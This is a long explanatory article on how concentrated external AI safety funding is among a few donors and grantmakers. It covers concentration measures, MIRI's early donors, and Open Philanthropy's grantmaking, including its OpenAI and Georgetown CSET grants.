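# Concentration of AI safety funding in a few donors and grantmakers

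## How money reaches AI safety work and how its concentration is measured

AI safety work is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. It includes running experiments on why models behave as they do, drafting safety laws, and bringing new people into the field through courses and fellowships.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Safety work outside the companies, done by nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers, depends mostly on grants, which are called external AI safety funding. For most of the field's history, a handful of rich people supplied those grants: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and, for nine months in 2022, the owners of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. A few dozen people chose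 who received the money. Concentration of this funding can mean either that few people own the money or that few people decide where it goes.

### The path of a dollar

A donor is the person or foundation whose money is given away. When the donors are Moskovitz and Tuna, their foundation, Good Ventures, can pay the grant, but Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, does most of the choosing. Coefficient is a grantmaker, an organisation or person that chooses which projects receive a donor's money. A program officer is the employee who investigates projects in one area and recommends grants.

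Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. An officer finds a possible grantee, usually by searching rather than waiting for an application, holds a first conversation, and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that person agrees, an investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers what the project would do, what might go wrong, and what the applicant could do with a larger or smaller sum. The officer then writes a longer case for the manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two.

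The holder of the money gets involved only at this stage, when Coefficient sends a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does its legal checks and gives its own approval. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. After payment, the officer usually checks in about every six months. Coefficient does not ask for a written report by default.

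The legal power to refuse a grant comes at the last step and is rarely used. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leadership had conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, a grant is decided once senior staff accept the officer's case. Donors can still shape grantmaking without refusing any grants, because they decide which fields to fund and staff may not propose grants they know a donor would dislike. The high approval rate could therefore mean that donors don't interfere or that staff have learned what not to propose.

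Officers also have some room to depart from their superiors. Under the rule in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, up to 40% of an officer's portfolio may be grants that have not persuaded senior staff, provided they could easily imagine supporting them if they knew more. Up to another 10% may go to "discretionary" grants, which need not meet that test and go through a much shorter approval process. That leaves at least half of the portfolio, which should persuade senior staff. An older wording from Open Philanthropy named the people to be persuaded as "Holden and Cari", meaning Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, and Cari Tuna, the donor.

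### Who pays and who chooses

Funding can be concentrated in a few donors who supply most of the money or in a few people who choose most of the recipients, and either kind of concentration can occur without the other.

Tallinn gives much of his money through grant rounds called the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He was the only donor in the 2025 round, but twelve outside evaluators, called recommenders, judged the applications in three groups. Each recommender estimated the value of giving each applicant an additional dollar. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists amounts that differ widely between groups. The three "Freedom Track" recommenders accounted for $1,561,000 of the funding recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, while the six "Main Track" recommenders accounted for $46,000. For Lightcone Infrastructure, which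 runs the web forum LessWrong, the Main Track accounted for $1,245,000 and the Freedom Track for $26,000. These gaps may overstate the disagreement, since recommenders have less reason to add money where a colleague has already allocated some. Still, a single committee that needed a majority might well have rejected one of the two applicants.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people by giving outside individuals a budget to award on their own judgement. SFF gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants between rounds. Manifund, a funding platform that publishes data on the field, also runs a regranting programme. In its post *Regranting in 2026* (2026), staff recall that four regrantors supplied the $143,000 with which the research group Timaeus started in August 2023. The post was an appeal for donations and picked out successes, so it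 is evidence of how regranting works but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

The donor still has some control over the decision. In the 2025 round, Tallinn set how far he would defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. Funders "always have final say", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, so the recommenders' independence depends on the donor.

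By contrast, the Emerging Challenges Fund has many donors. It is open to anyone, though Longview Philanthropy, the donor adviser that runs it, is now closing it. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That is as broad a donor base as any in the field, but Longview's grantmakers decided where all the money went.

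Larger donors may follow one adviser as well. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes a service for people who give over $1 million a year, in which Longview recommends grants and the donors either pay the recipients directly or contribute to its funds. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a similar arrangement, in which other donors can take vetted lists from Coefficient. These donors can turn a recommendation down, unlike contributors to a pooled fund. If they rarely do, one adviser is in effect deciding where many donors' money goes.

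The table lists the main funders at the start of November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It shows separately where each funder's money comes from and who decides which grants to make.

| Funder | Whose money | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Its program officers and leadership |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's stake in OpenAI | A small team under Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder |
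| Longview Philanthropy | The donors it advises | Its staff, with the donors' agreement |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | Its staff |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Part-time recommenders, then the funders |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller funders | Part-time evaluators, then the funders |
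| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Its staff, with an advisory board |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | Its staff |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | A foundation that he and his sister set up |
| Manifund | Users of the platform | Those users and the regrantors |
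| Transformative AI Fund | Donations and a seed grant | One full-time fund head, with advisers |

### Three measures

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share, which is its grants in a year divided by all funders' grants that year. It shows what fraction of its funding the field would lose if that funder left, but not whether the rest comes from one other large foundation or fifty small ones.

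The effective number of funders takes all the shares into account. Square each funder's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. Take an invented field with four funders, whose shares are 70, 15, 10 and 5%:

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.525

1 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 1.9

The field has four funders but is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders. Four equal funders would give a sum of squared shares of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. The sum of squared shares is the chance that two dollars drawn at random came from the same funder. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

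Small funders barely change the effective number of funders. If five funders of 1% each replaced the 5% funder, the field would have eight funders instead of four, but the effective number would rise only from 1.90 to 1.91. As long as the largest funder holds 70%, the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.04, however many small funders join. This makes the measure sensible for judging what happens if the largest funder leaves, but misleading about whether an unusual project can find a backer, since one willing funder with 1% of the money may be enough.

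The same formula can measure how concentrated decisions are. Suppose the 70% funder divides its budget equally among seven officers who choose independently, while each of the other three funders has one decider. The squared shares add up to 0.105, which gives 9.5 effective deciders. If instead one person writes the large funder's recommendations and all three smaller funders follow them, there is 1 effective decider. Each funder's share of the money is the same in both cases. With real funders, it is hard to judge how independent the deciders are. Seven officers whose grants all need the same manager's approval count as fewer than seven deciders, but no formula can determine how many fewer.

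Grantee dependence is the share of an organisation's budget that comes from its largest funder. A group that spends $2 million a year and receives $1.5 million of it from one foundation has a dependence of 75%. Concentration across the whole field does not determine grantee dependence. A field with ten equal funders has an effective number of funders of 10, but if no two of them support the same grantee, every grantee gets its whole budget from one funder.

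A list of supporters does not show how concentrated a group's funding is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among the principal backers of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in that year's round, including a $719,000 matching pledge that Tallinn pays only as outside donors also give. If that was SFF's entire contribution, it made up about 3% of the total.

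### What the figures miss

By definition, all three measures exclude the companies' own safety budgets. If company teams do a large part of the world's safety research, a funder with 70% of the external money pays for far less than 70% of the work.

Government money is also hard to classify because it is mixed with money from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled fund of over £27 million called the Alignment Project. Its backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no published amount for any of these backers, so an outsider cannot divide the fund into public, corporate and philanthropic shares.

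Unpublished grants distort the totals most at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. It publishes many of its grants but makes exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for instance for people who work in sensitive political settings. Its public database also has gaps that this policy does not explain. On 1 November 2026 it did not contain the $160 million grant to Resolution, a research organisation, that Coefficient had announced in July. Totals in the database also change. The 2025 total for one fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Any funding share calculated from the database therefore depends on the date of access and probably understates Coefficient's weight.

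Compilers guess the totals for funders that report little or nothing. Manifund runs Trace, a database of several thousand AI safety grants, and its staff say that their totals for non-reporting funders are best guesses and that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels. Trace lists a total of $47 million for AISTOF but has records of individual grants for only 9% of that. Forecasts are even less certain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's expected giving for 2026 at $350 million, and the November edition put it at $200 million.

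Adding up even a complete list of grants would count some dollars twice, once when a funder gives them to an intermediary and again when the intermediary grants them out. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. This double counting also makes funding look less concentrated than it is. In the invented case, suppose that the 15% funder spends only what the 70% funder gives it, and that the 70% excludes that money. The true shares are then 85, 10 and 5%, and the effective number drops from 1.9 to 1.4. Real funders overlap in this way too. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money and supplied just under half of SFF's main round in 2026.

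Funding totals do not show the ties between advisers. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for SFF in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Longview advises donors who have no connection to Moskovitz, but Open Philanthropy recommended $15,162,840 towards Longview's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024). The grant does not prove that Longview's recommendations follow Open Philanthropy's, but it is a reason to look at who pays Longview's staff before counting the two as separate grantmakers.

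## The first large donors, 2000 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For much of its first 15 years it was almost the only organisation devoted to AI risk, so its accounts are the best record of who funded this work before any large foundation did.

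### Who paid for the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, began giving to the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisers before the campaign ended, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax forms by a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate. The reader found that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of the revenue, rather than the expected broad base of small donors.

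Thiel still supplied a large share of the institute's funding three years later. Karnofsky (2011) published interview notes in which the institute's staff estimated that it had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be 36 to 50% of the total. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces figures from the tax filings, lists contributions of $756,002 for 2010, which would make Thiel's share about a third.

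ProPublica lists no donors to MIRI, but MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) includes a table of donors for the year starting in March 2013. The table excludes $89,000 of in-kind gifts.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems | $525,000 | 33% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 16% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
| Other individuals, with matching by their employers | $690,000 | 44% |
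| Affinity card and similar schemes | $5,000 | under 1% |

McCaleb donated XRP, a cryptocurrency, which MIRI valued at its market price on the day of the gift. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000, so his true share was probably larger than a third.

Even if all the other donors were tiny, these shares give an effective number of funders of about 7, which is a broad base for a single organisation. Small donors remained important after that year. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that a summer campaign had raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. The campaign brought in two-fifths of the year's contributions.

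Hundreds of people gave to MIRI, but they judged it less independently than that number suggests. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who replied, 25 had found it through Yudkowsky's writing, 21 of them through his posts on two blogs and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI also reported that it had great difficulty winning donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about existential risk, rationality or effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good).

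Large donors also influenced when others gave. In the winter of 2013 Thiel matched every donation dollar for dollar. MIRI (2013) announced that he would add three dollars for each dollar from people who gave at least $5,000 and had previously given less than that in total, so a newcomer's $5,000 would bring in $20,000. Outsiders can learn little from such an offer about how much extra money a campaign raised, since they cannot know what Thiel would have given without it.

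Thiel's share of contributions over the whole period was smaller than his early gifts suggest. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, which equals 18% of the $8.9 million in contributions reported in the tax filings for 2010 to 2016. If that total covers everything he gave, his true share was below 18%, because his gifts began four years before 2010. Contributions rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $5.8 million in 2017, when cryptocurrency investors and Open Philanthropy made large gifts.

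In its early years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on individual donors, who each decided independently whether to give. It began applying for grants only in late 2013 and had received none by March 2014, apart from free advertising from Google. Three donors, Jed McCaleb, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, supplied 56% of its funding in 2013–14.

### Jaan Tallinn becomes a donor

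The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. They told this story to show a sceptical charity evaluator that impressive people backed them, and a few days of conversations could establish only that the people Tallinn met had no answer ready. But the story explains why he gave money before the subject had any academic standing.

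Jaan Tallinn's first recorded campaign ran from December 2010 to January 2011, when he and Edwin Evans, who later chaired MIRI's board, matched donations up to $125,000. An older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, dating from after 2017, credits Tallinn with $1,085,447, including matching money that his gifts attracted. So by 2017 he had given MIRI less than Thiel had.

Tallinn did more than Thiel to create new organizations to fund. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit near Boston, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. Both study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. They gave work on AI risk a base in a leading university and a link to mainstream AI researchers, neither of which the Singularity Institute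 had secured in its first decade. Tallinn made his giving decisions alone, though he needed the agreement of a handful of colleagues to found the institutes. He later delegated much of the choice of grants to the recommenders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 FLI held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, with MIRI's help. Later that month Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The sum was more than six times the contributions MIRI received in 2015.

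FLI invited research proposals for the money, received nearly 300, and had outside experts review them. Open Philanthropy followed the review closely, concluded that Musk's gift would not cover all the good proposals, and added about $1 million. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, an unofficial compilation, puts the 2015 awards at $7 million for 37 projects. The average award was about $190,000, enough to pay for a junior researcher for a year or two. Many winners worked in university departments, which helped make safety a subject academics could apply for grants to study.

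The competition separated the decision to spend from the choice of recipients. Musk alone decided to give most of the money, and Open Philanthropy's leaders decided to give the rest. FLI's reviewers and staff chose among the applicants. The Singularity Institute's donors had decided both whether to give and which organisation to fund.

### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy into AI after several years as a critic of the Singularity Institute. He had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures. When readers asked him about the Singularity Institute in 2010, he took the risk from AI seriously but did not think the institute was a strong place to give. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* he admitted that he knew about the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the institute's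 president.

By the 2011 interview, he accepted much of the theory, agreeing that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence and that one with good goals would be enormously valuable. But he doubted the team. He saw no patents, no commercially viable inventions and few publications outside philosophy, and he noted that the people best placed to judge the arguments mostly ignored them. Some supporters had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, given what was at stake. He and the institute's staff rejected this argument.

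Karnofsky also suggested that the institute prove itself by making useful products in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff disagreed because they thought that publishing knowledge broadly useful for building powerful AI could bring on the danger they were trying to prevent. The same disagreement came up again when Open Philanthropy began to fund an AI developer.

Early donors also influenced Karnofsky. The institute's staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might move him towards changing his mind. He and Tallinn corresponded in May and June 2011, and Dario Amodei, a young scientist who would later work at OpenAI, joined their first phone call. The exchange did not win Karnofsky over, and he published a long critique of the institute a year later. Still, a potential donor had treated an existing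 donor's judgement as evidence, which is a reason to be careful about counting the early funders as separate judges of the same idea.

Open Philanthropy's view of the cause changed in 2015 and 2016. The Puerto Rico conference and the FLI competition had shown that established AI researchers would work on safety if someone paid them. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI since 2011, left in 2015 to do research for Karnofsky's organisation. Karnofsky made the public case in a series of blog posts in spring 2016. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within twenty years. He argued that few philanthropists worked on the risks and that Open Philanthropy should make them a major priority. His argument required only a probability high enough to justify action by a funder willing to lose its money. Critics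 disputed the 10% as a guess that no data could check.

The first grant to MIRI followed in 2016, for $500,000. If MIRI booked all of it that year, an organisation that Karnofsky had doubted for years now depended on him for 22% of its contributions.

Karnofsky investigated the cause, wrote the argument for it and led the organisation that acted on it. Open Philanthropy's older rule was that grants should persuade "Holden and Cari", so Karnofsky and Cari Tuna probably decided the matter together. Dustin Moskovitz could have refused, since most of the money was his. Two or three people therefore made the choice that led Open Philanthropy to become the field's largest funder.

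### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory founded in late 2015. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. The grant was more than three times MIRI's total contributions from 2010 to 2016.

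OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with the proposal for general support and a board seat. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and their own technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It thought that a few organisations in industry were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers, and that only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clearly met that description. It expected such organisations to be essential because they could employ safety researchers and make concern about AI risk respectable. It also thought that a funder close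 to one of them could push it towards safety while learning about the field.

Open Philanthropy had other reasons for making the grant so large. It thought the cause would matter most if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted ten-year plans, so it preferred being able to respond to many possible futures over betting on one line of research. It usually hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but this was less of a worry with OpenAI than with most grantees in the field because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

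Open Philanthropy's 2017 case for funding OpenAI is consistent with Karnofsky's doubts in 2011. He had told the Singularity Institute that it lacked impressive achievements and visible technical talent, and OpenAI had both. In 2017 Open Philanthropy dealt less fully with the danger that the institute's staff had raised in reply, that building powerful AI might itself bring the harm closer. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was advancing AI research, and general support would help pay for that work along with the safety research.

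Open Philanthropy did discuss one related disagreement. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it expected the two organisations' different starting assumptions to lead to productive discussion. It counted both shared values and different assumptions in favour of the partnership, so this part of its case is hard to test, because almost any relationship between the two would have supported it.

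Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He intended to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk or the partnership was helping it become one.

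Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties at the end of its announcement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter for more than appearances, because Open Philanthropy said that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations rested largely on its technical advisers' views. Amodei and Christiano may have been among the people best able to judge, but a reader cannot tell how much of the judgement came from advisers with no stake in it.

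In August 2017, five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website, though it continued to record relationships internally. Critics have pointed out that its policy did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a decision. After the grant, both Amodei siblings became vice-presidents at OpenAI, and they later left to found Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested. The grant did not necessarily cause the promotions, but this sequence of events shows why public disclosure was useful.

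Opinions of the grant now depend mostly on what OpenAI would have done without it. One defender, who reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". On this account, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Alternatively, its other early backers might have given more.

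It is easy to accept that the grant had no effect on whether OpenAI was founded, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when the money arrived. Whether the grant sped OpenAI up is harder to settle. A sceptic replied that without the $30 million, OpenAI might have run out of money before it had achieved enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019. Both accounts could be right, because the grant may have delayed the move to a for-profit structure and also paid for the research that attracted investors. Weighing the two effects would require knowing how close OpenAI came to running out of money in 2018 and what its other donors would have done.

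The dispute is also about the board seat. Karnofsky has since described it as a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. Some critics think that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous and that a few years of influence over its governance did not justify the grant. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. OpenAI's importance makes any influence Karnofsky had more valuable, but it also makes the grant more harmful if he had little. To judge the grant, we most need evidence of whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", a question Open Philanthropy had promised to ask.

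Good Ventures, which supplied the money, described the grant on its website in nearly the same words as Open Philanthropy and gave no separate reasoning. The decision, like the choice of cause, was probably made by Karnofsky and Tuna. Karnofsky would also take the board seat.

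## How Open Philanthropy's program officers chose grants, 2017 to 2021

Karnofsky and Tuna chose AI risk as a cause, but other Open Philanthropy staff investigated most of the AI grants that followed, and four people did much of this work. Daniel Dewey, who came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, covered technical safety research. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, covered AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, oversaw work on several catastrophic risks, including AI, until he left in late 2021 to run the FTX Future Fund. Claire Zabel funded groups that drew people into effective altruism and work on the long-term future, some of whom later took AI safety jobs.

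The four program officers each had a separate area, so fewer than four people probably judged any one grant. A governance group that wanted money in 2019 mainly had to persuade Muehlhauser. Colleagues, managers and technical advisers could question his case, but Open Philanthropy's stated aim was for the best-informed person to decide. The field has remained short of grantmakers. A rough estimate in March 2026 put the number of full-time staff investigating AI safety grants at 30 to 60 across all funders.

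### From first contact to renewal

Helen Toner managed the logistics of grants in Open Philanthropy's early years. Coefficient Giving still publishes her account of how a grant went from idea to payment, with changes up to March 2017.

Program officers often heard about people and projects to fund from others in the field, and sometimes went looking for them. *Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky 2013) describes a spectrum from passive funders, who choose among other people's proposals, to active funders, who help develop a strategy and then find people to carry it out. Even passive funders affect which proposals they receive. Open Philanthropy found that the interest it showed in a cause, including its willingness to pay, strongly influenced which opportunities it came across.

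Program officers particularly liked two kinds of grant, neither of which required a track record. The first went to unusually able people who had a reasonable idea and too little money. The officer did not need to find the idea exciting, because it mainly served to show that the person had a use for more money. The second went to projects that filled an obvious gap in a field, as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had done by giving academics their first dedicated round of AI safety grants.

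The early stages were much the same as today's. An officer who wanted to pursue an idea took a first look at the basics, then asked senior staff for permission to express "strong interest". Open Philanthropy required this check so that applicants would not spend weeks making the case for a grant it did not want.

The program officer and the applicant then settled the details of the grant. For some grants, another staff member questioned the case intensively but could not veto the grant. The officer wrote up the case for senior colleagues, who looked more closely at larger grants and at those from officers they did not yet know well. Open Philanthropy hoped that as trust grew, its leaders would check only a claim or two and otherwise rely on the officer.

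According to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every grant in 2016, so one of the donors, Tuna, had agreed to each recommendation before it went out. The legal decision came later, as it does now. It usually belonged to a charity, because since mid-2015 most of the money had come from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on a donor's advice.

The procedure became more formal over time. Open Philanthropy's *What “Open” means to us* (2021) divided it into grant investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. Staff had at first expected to publish a detailed review of how each grant performed, but they had dropped that expectation by March 2018. Open Philanthropy explained that its approach to risk made it much less useful to hold grantees to account for each result.

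A renewal needed a new recommendation, often from someone with a stake in the earlier decision. Muehlhauser investigated both the grant that created a think tank at Georgetown University in 2019 and its large renewal in 2021. He knew the grantee better than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, but he was also assessing his own earlier recommendation.

### Why hits-based giving favours one judge

Open Philanthropy called its approach to risk "hits-based giving". It meant accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes. Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's explanation in 2016, with an example in which a $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 deaths. Another $1 million grant would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected benefit is the same:

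0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500

Karnofsky was willing to fund either, and was open to projects more than 90% likely to fail if a success would be large enough. He expected the best opportunities to look more like the second grant. Foundations do not need to make a profit or win votes, so they can fund ideas that companies and governments would reject. He also pointed to past successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many credit with starting the Green Revolution in crop yields.

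Famous successes are a biased sample because failed grants are rarely written about. Karnofsky acknowledged this but thought the bias was limited, since the philanthropists behind his examples would have appeared on short lists of the most prominent donors in their fields. His reply shows that large hits happen, but not how often a new funder in a new field should expect one.

The same theory led him to want very few people making decisions. He argued that a compromise among many people with different views would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be extraordinary. An officer who had spent years on a subject might see something hard to explain to colleagues. He would question officers about points that seemed doubtful, without requiring them to explain all their thinking.

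Suppose a good but strange project appeals to one in five reviewers. A single reviewer would approve it 20% of the time, while a committee of five that needs three votes would approve it only about 6% of the time. But a single reviewer would also have a 20% chance of approving a bad project that appeals to one in five people. Giving the decision to one person therefore helps only if that person's enthusiasm is a better guide to a project's quality than a typical reviewer's.

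Open Philanthropy could not easily check whether a program officer chose grants well. If every grant has a 10% chance of a hit, an officer has a 35% chance of having no hits after ten grants and a 12% chance after twenty. This calculation assumes that the grants are independent and have clear results. Real grants are harder to judge, because the benefits of AI safety work may take decades to appear and people may never agree on them. A good officer and a poor one could therefore have similar records for years.

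Officers also tended to know the people they funded. Open Philanthropy hired them partly for their connections, and Karnofsky wrote that some were friends with many of their best potential advisers and grantees. He refused to make friends withdraw from advising him or seeking money, because he thought this would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Instead, staff were to disclose relationships to decision-makers, look for the best opposing arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. These measures could catch a biased judgement about a particular friend, but would do less to counter a belief that officers, advisers and applicants had all picked up in the same circles.

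From 2019, Open Philanthropy tried to test some of those beliefs. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a research team that examined whether powerful AI would come soon, develop quickly, change the world greatly and be dangerous. The team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the argument and find its mistakes even if they did not trust the staff. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, and Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson worked on when transformative AI might arrive. This gave outsiders much more to argue with than a grant announcement did. But the research addressed the reasons for funding AI safety at all, so even a reader who accepted every conclusion would not know whether Muehlhauser or Dewey had picked the right grantees.

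Outsiders had limited information about why Open Philanthropy made particular grants. Program officers wrote their arguments for internal use, and after the main approval, other staff turned them into public versions. Karnofsky wanted this division of work so that officers would not avoid grants that were hard to defend in public. Starting in 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant, though it listed almost all of them in a database.

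### Creating a grantee at Georgetown

An active funder can help start an organisation. In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (2015), Karnofsky wrote that this had surprised him, since investors rarely create the companies they own. He had skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten well-known American think tanks and found that a funder had played a major part in starting five of them, including Brookings and Heritage. He suggested that nonprofit founders often wait until they know a funder is interested, because they take a financial risk with no prospect of getting rich. He still regarded creating an organisation as "something of a last resort", since it takes far more work than supporting an existing one.

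In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank that would advise American policymakers on technology and national security, beginning with AI. This was Open Philanthropy's largest grant at the time, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019).

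Muehlhauser investigated the grant and announced it in February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019), but that does not establish that the centre was his idea. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Toner, who had left Open Philanthropy and spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, became director of strategy. In July 2019 she said that she had been setting up the centre for six to nine months, so she had started around the time of the grant or a little before. Years later she told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that "we decided there should be a centre", without distinguishing the founders' role from the funder's. Open Philanthropy said its support had "incubated" the centre.

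The case for the grant rested heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy had talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking and concluded that they respected him. It also thought he was unusually alert to the dangers of new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It believed that security officials often cared too much about keeping a technological lead, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse. Better advice might change their priorities. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needed a long commitment.

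Open Philanthropy published four worries about the grant. It worried that too little might be known about advanced AI to give useful advice yet, that the centre's work might draw attention that led to premature regulation, and that Matheny might leave, in which case it would have to reconsider its support. It also noted that new organisations usually run into problems nobody has foreseen. It did not list the centre's dependence on a single funder, or that Toner, a senior member of the new team, was a former Open Philanthropy employee, although it mentioned her old job in her biography.

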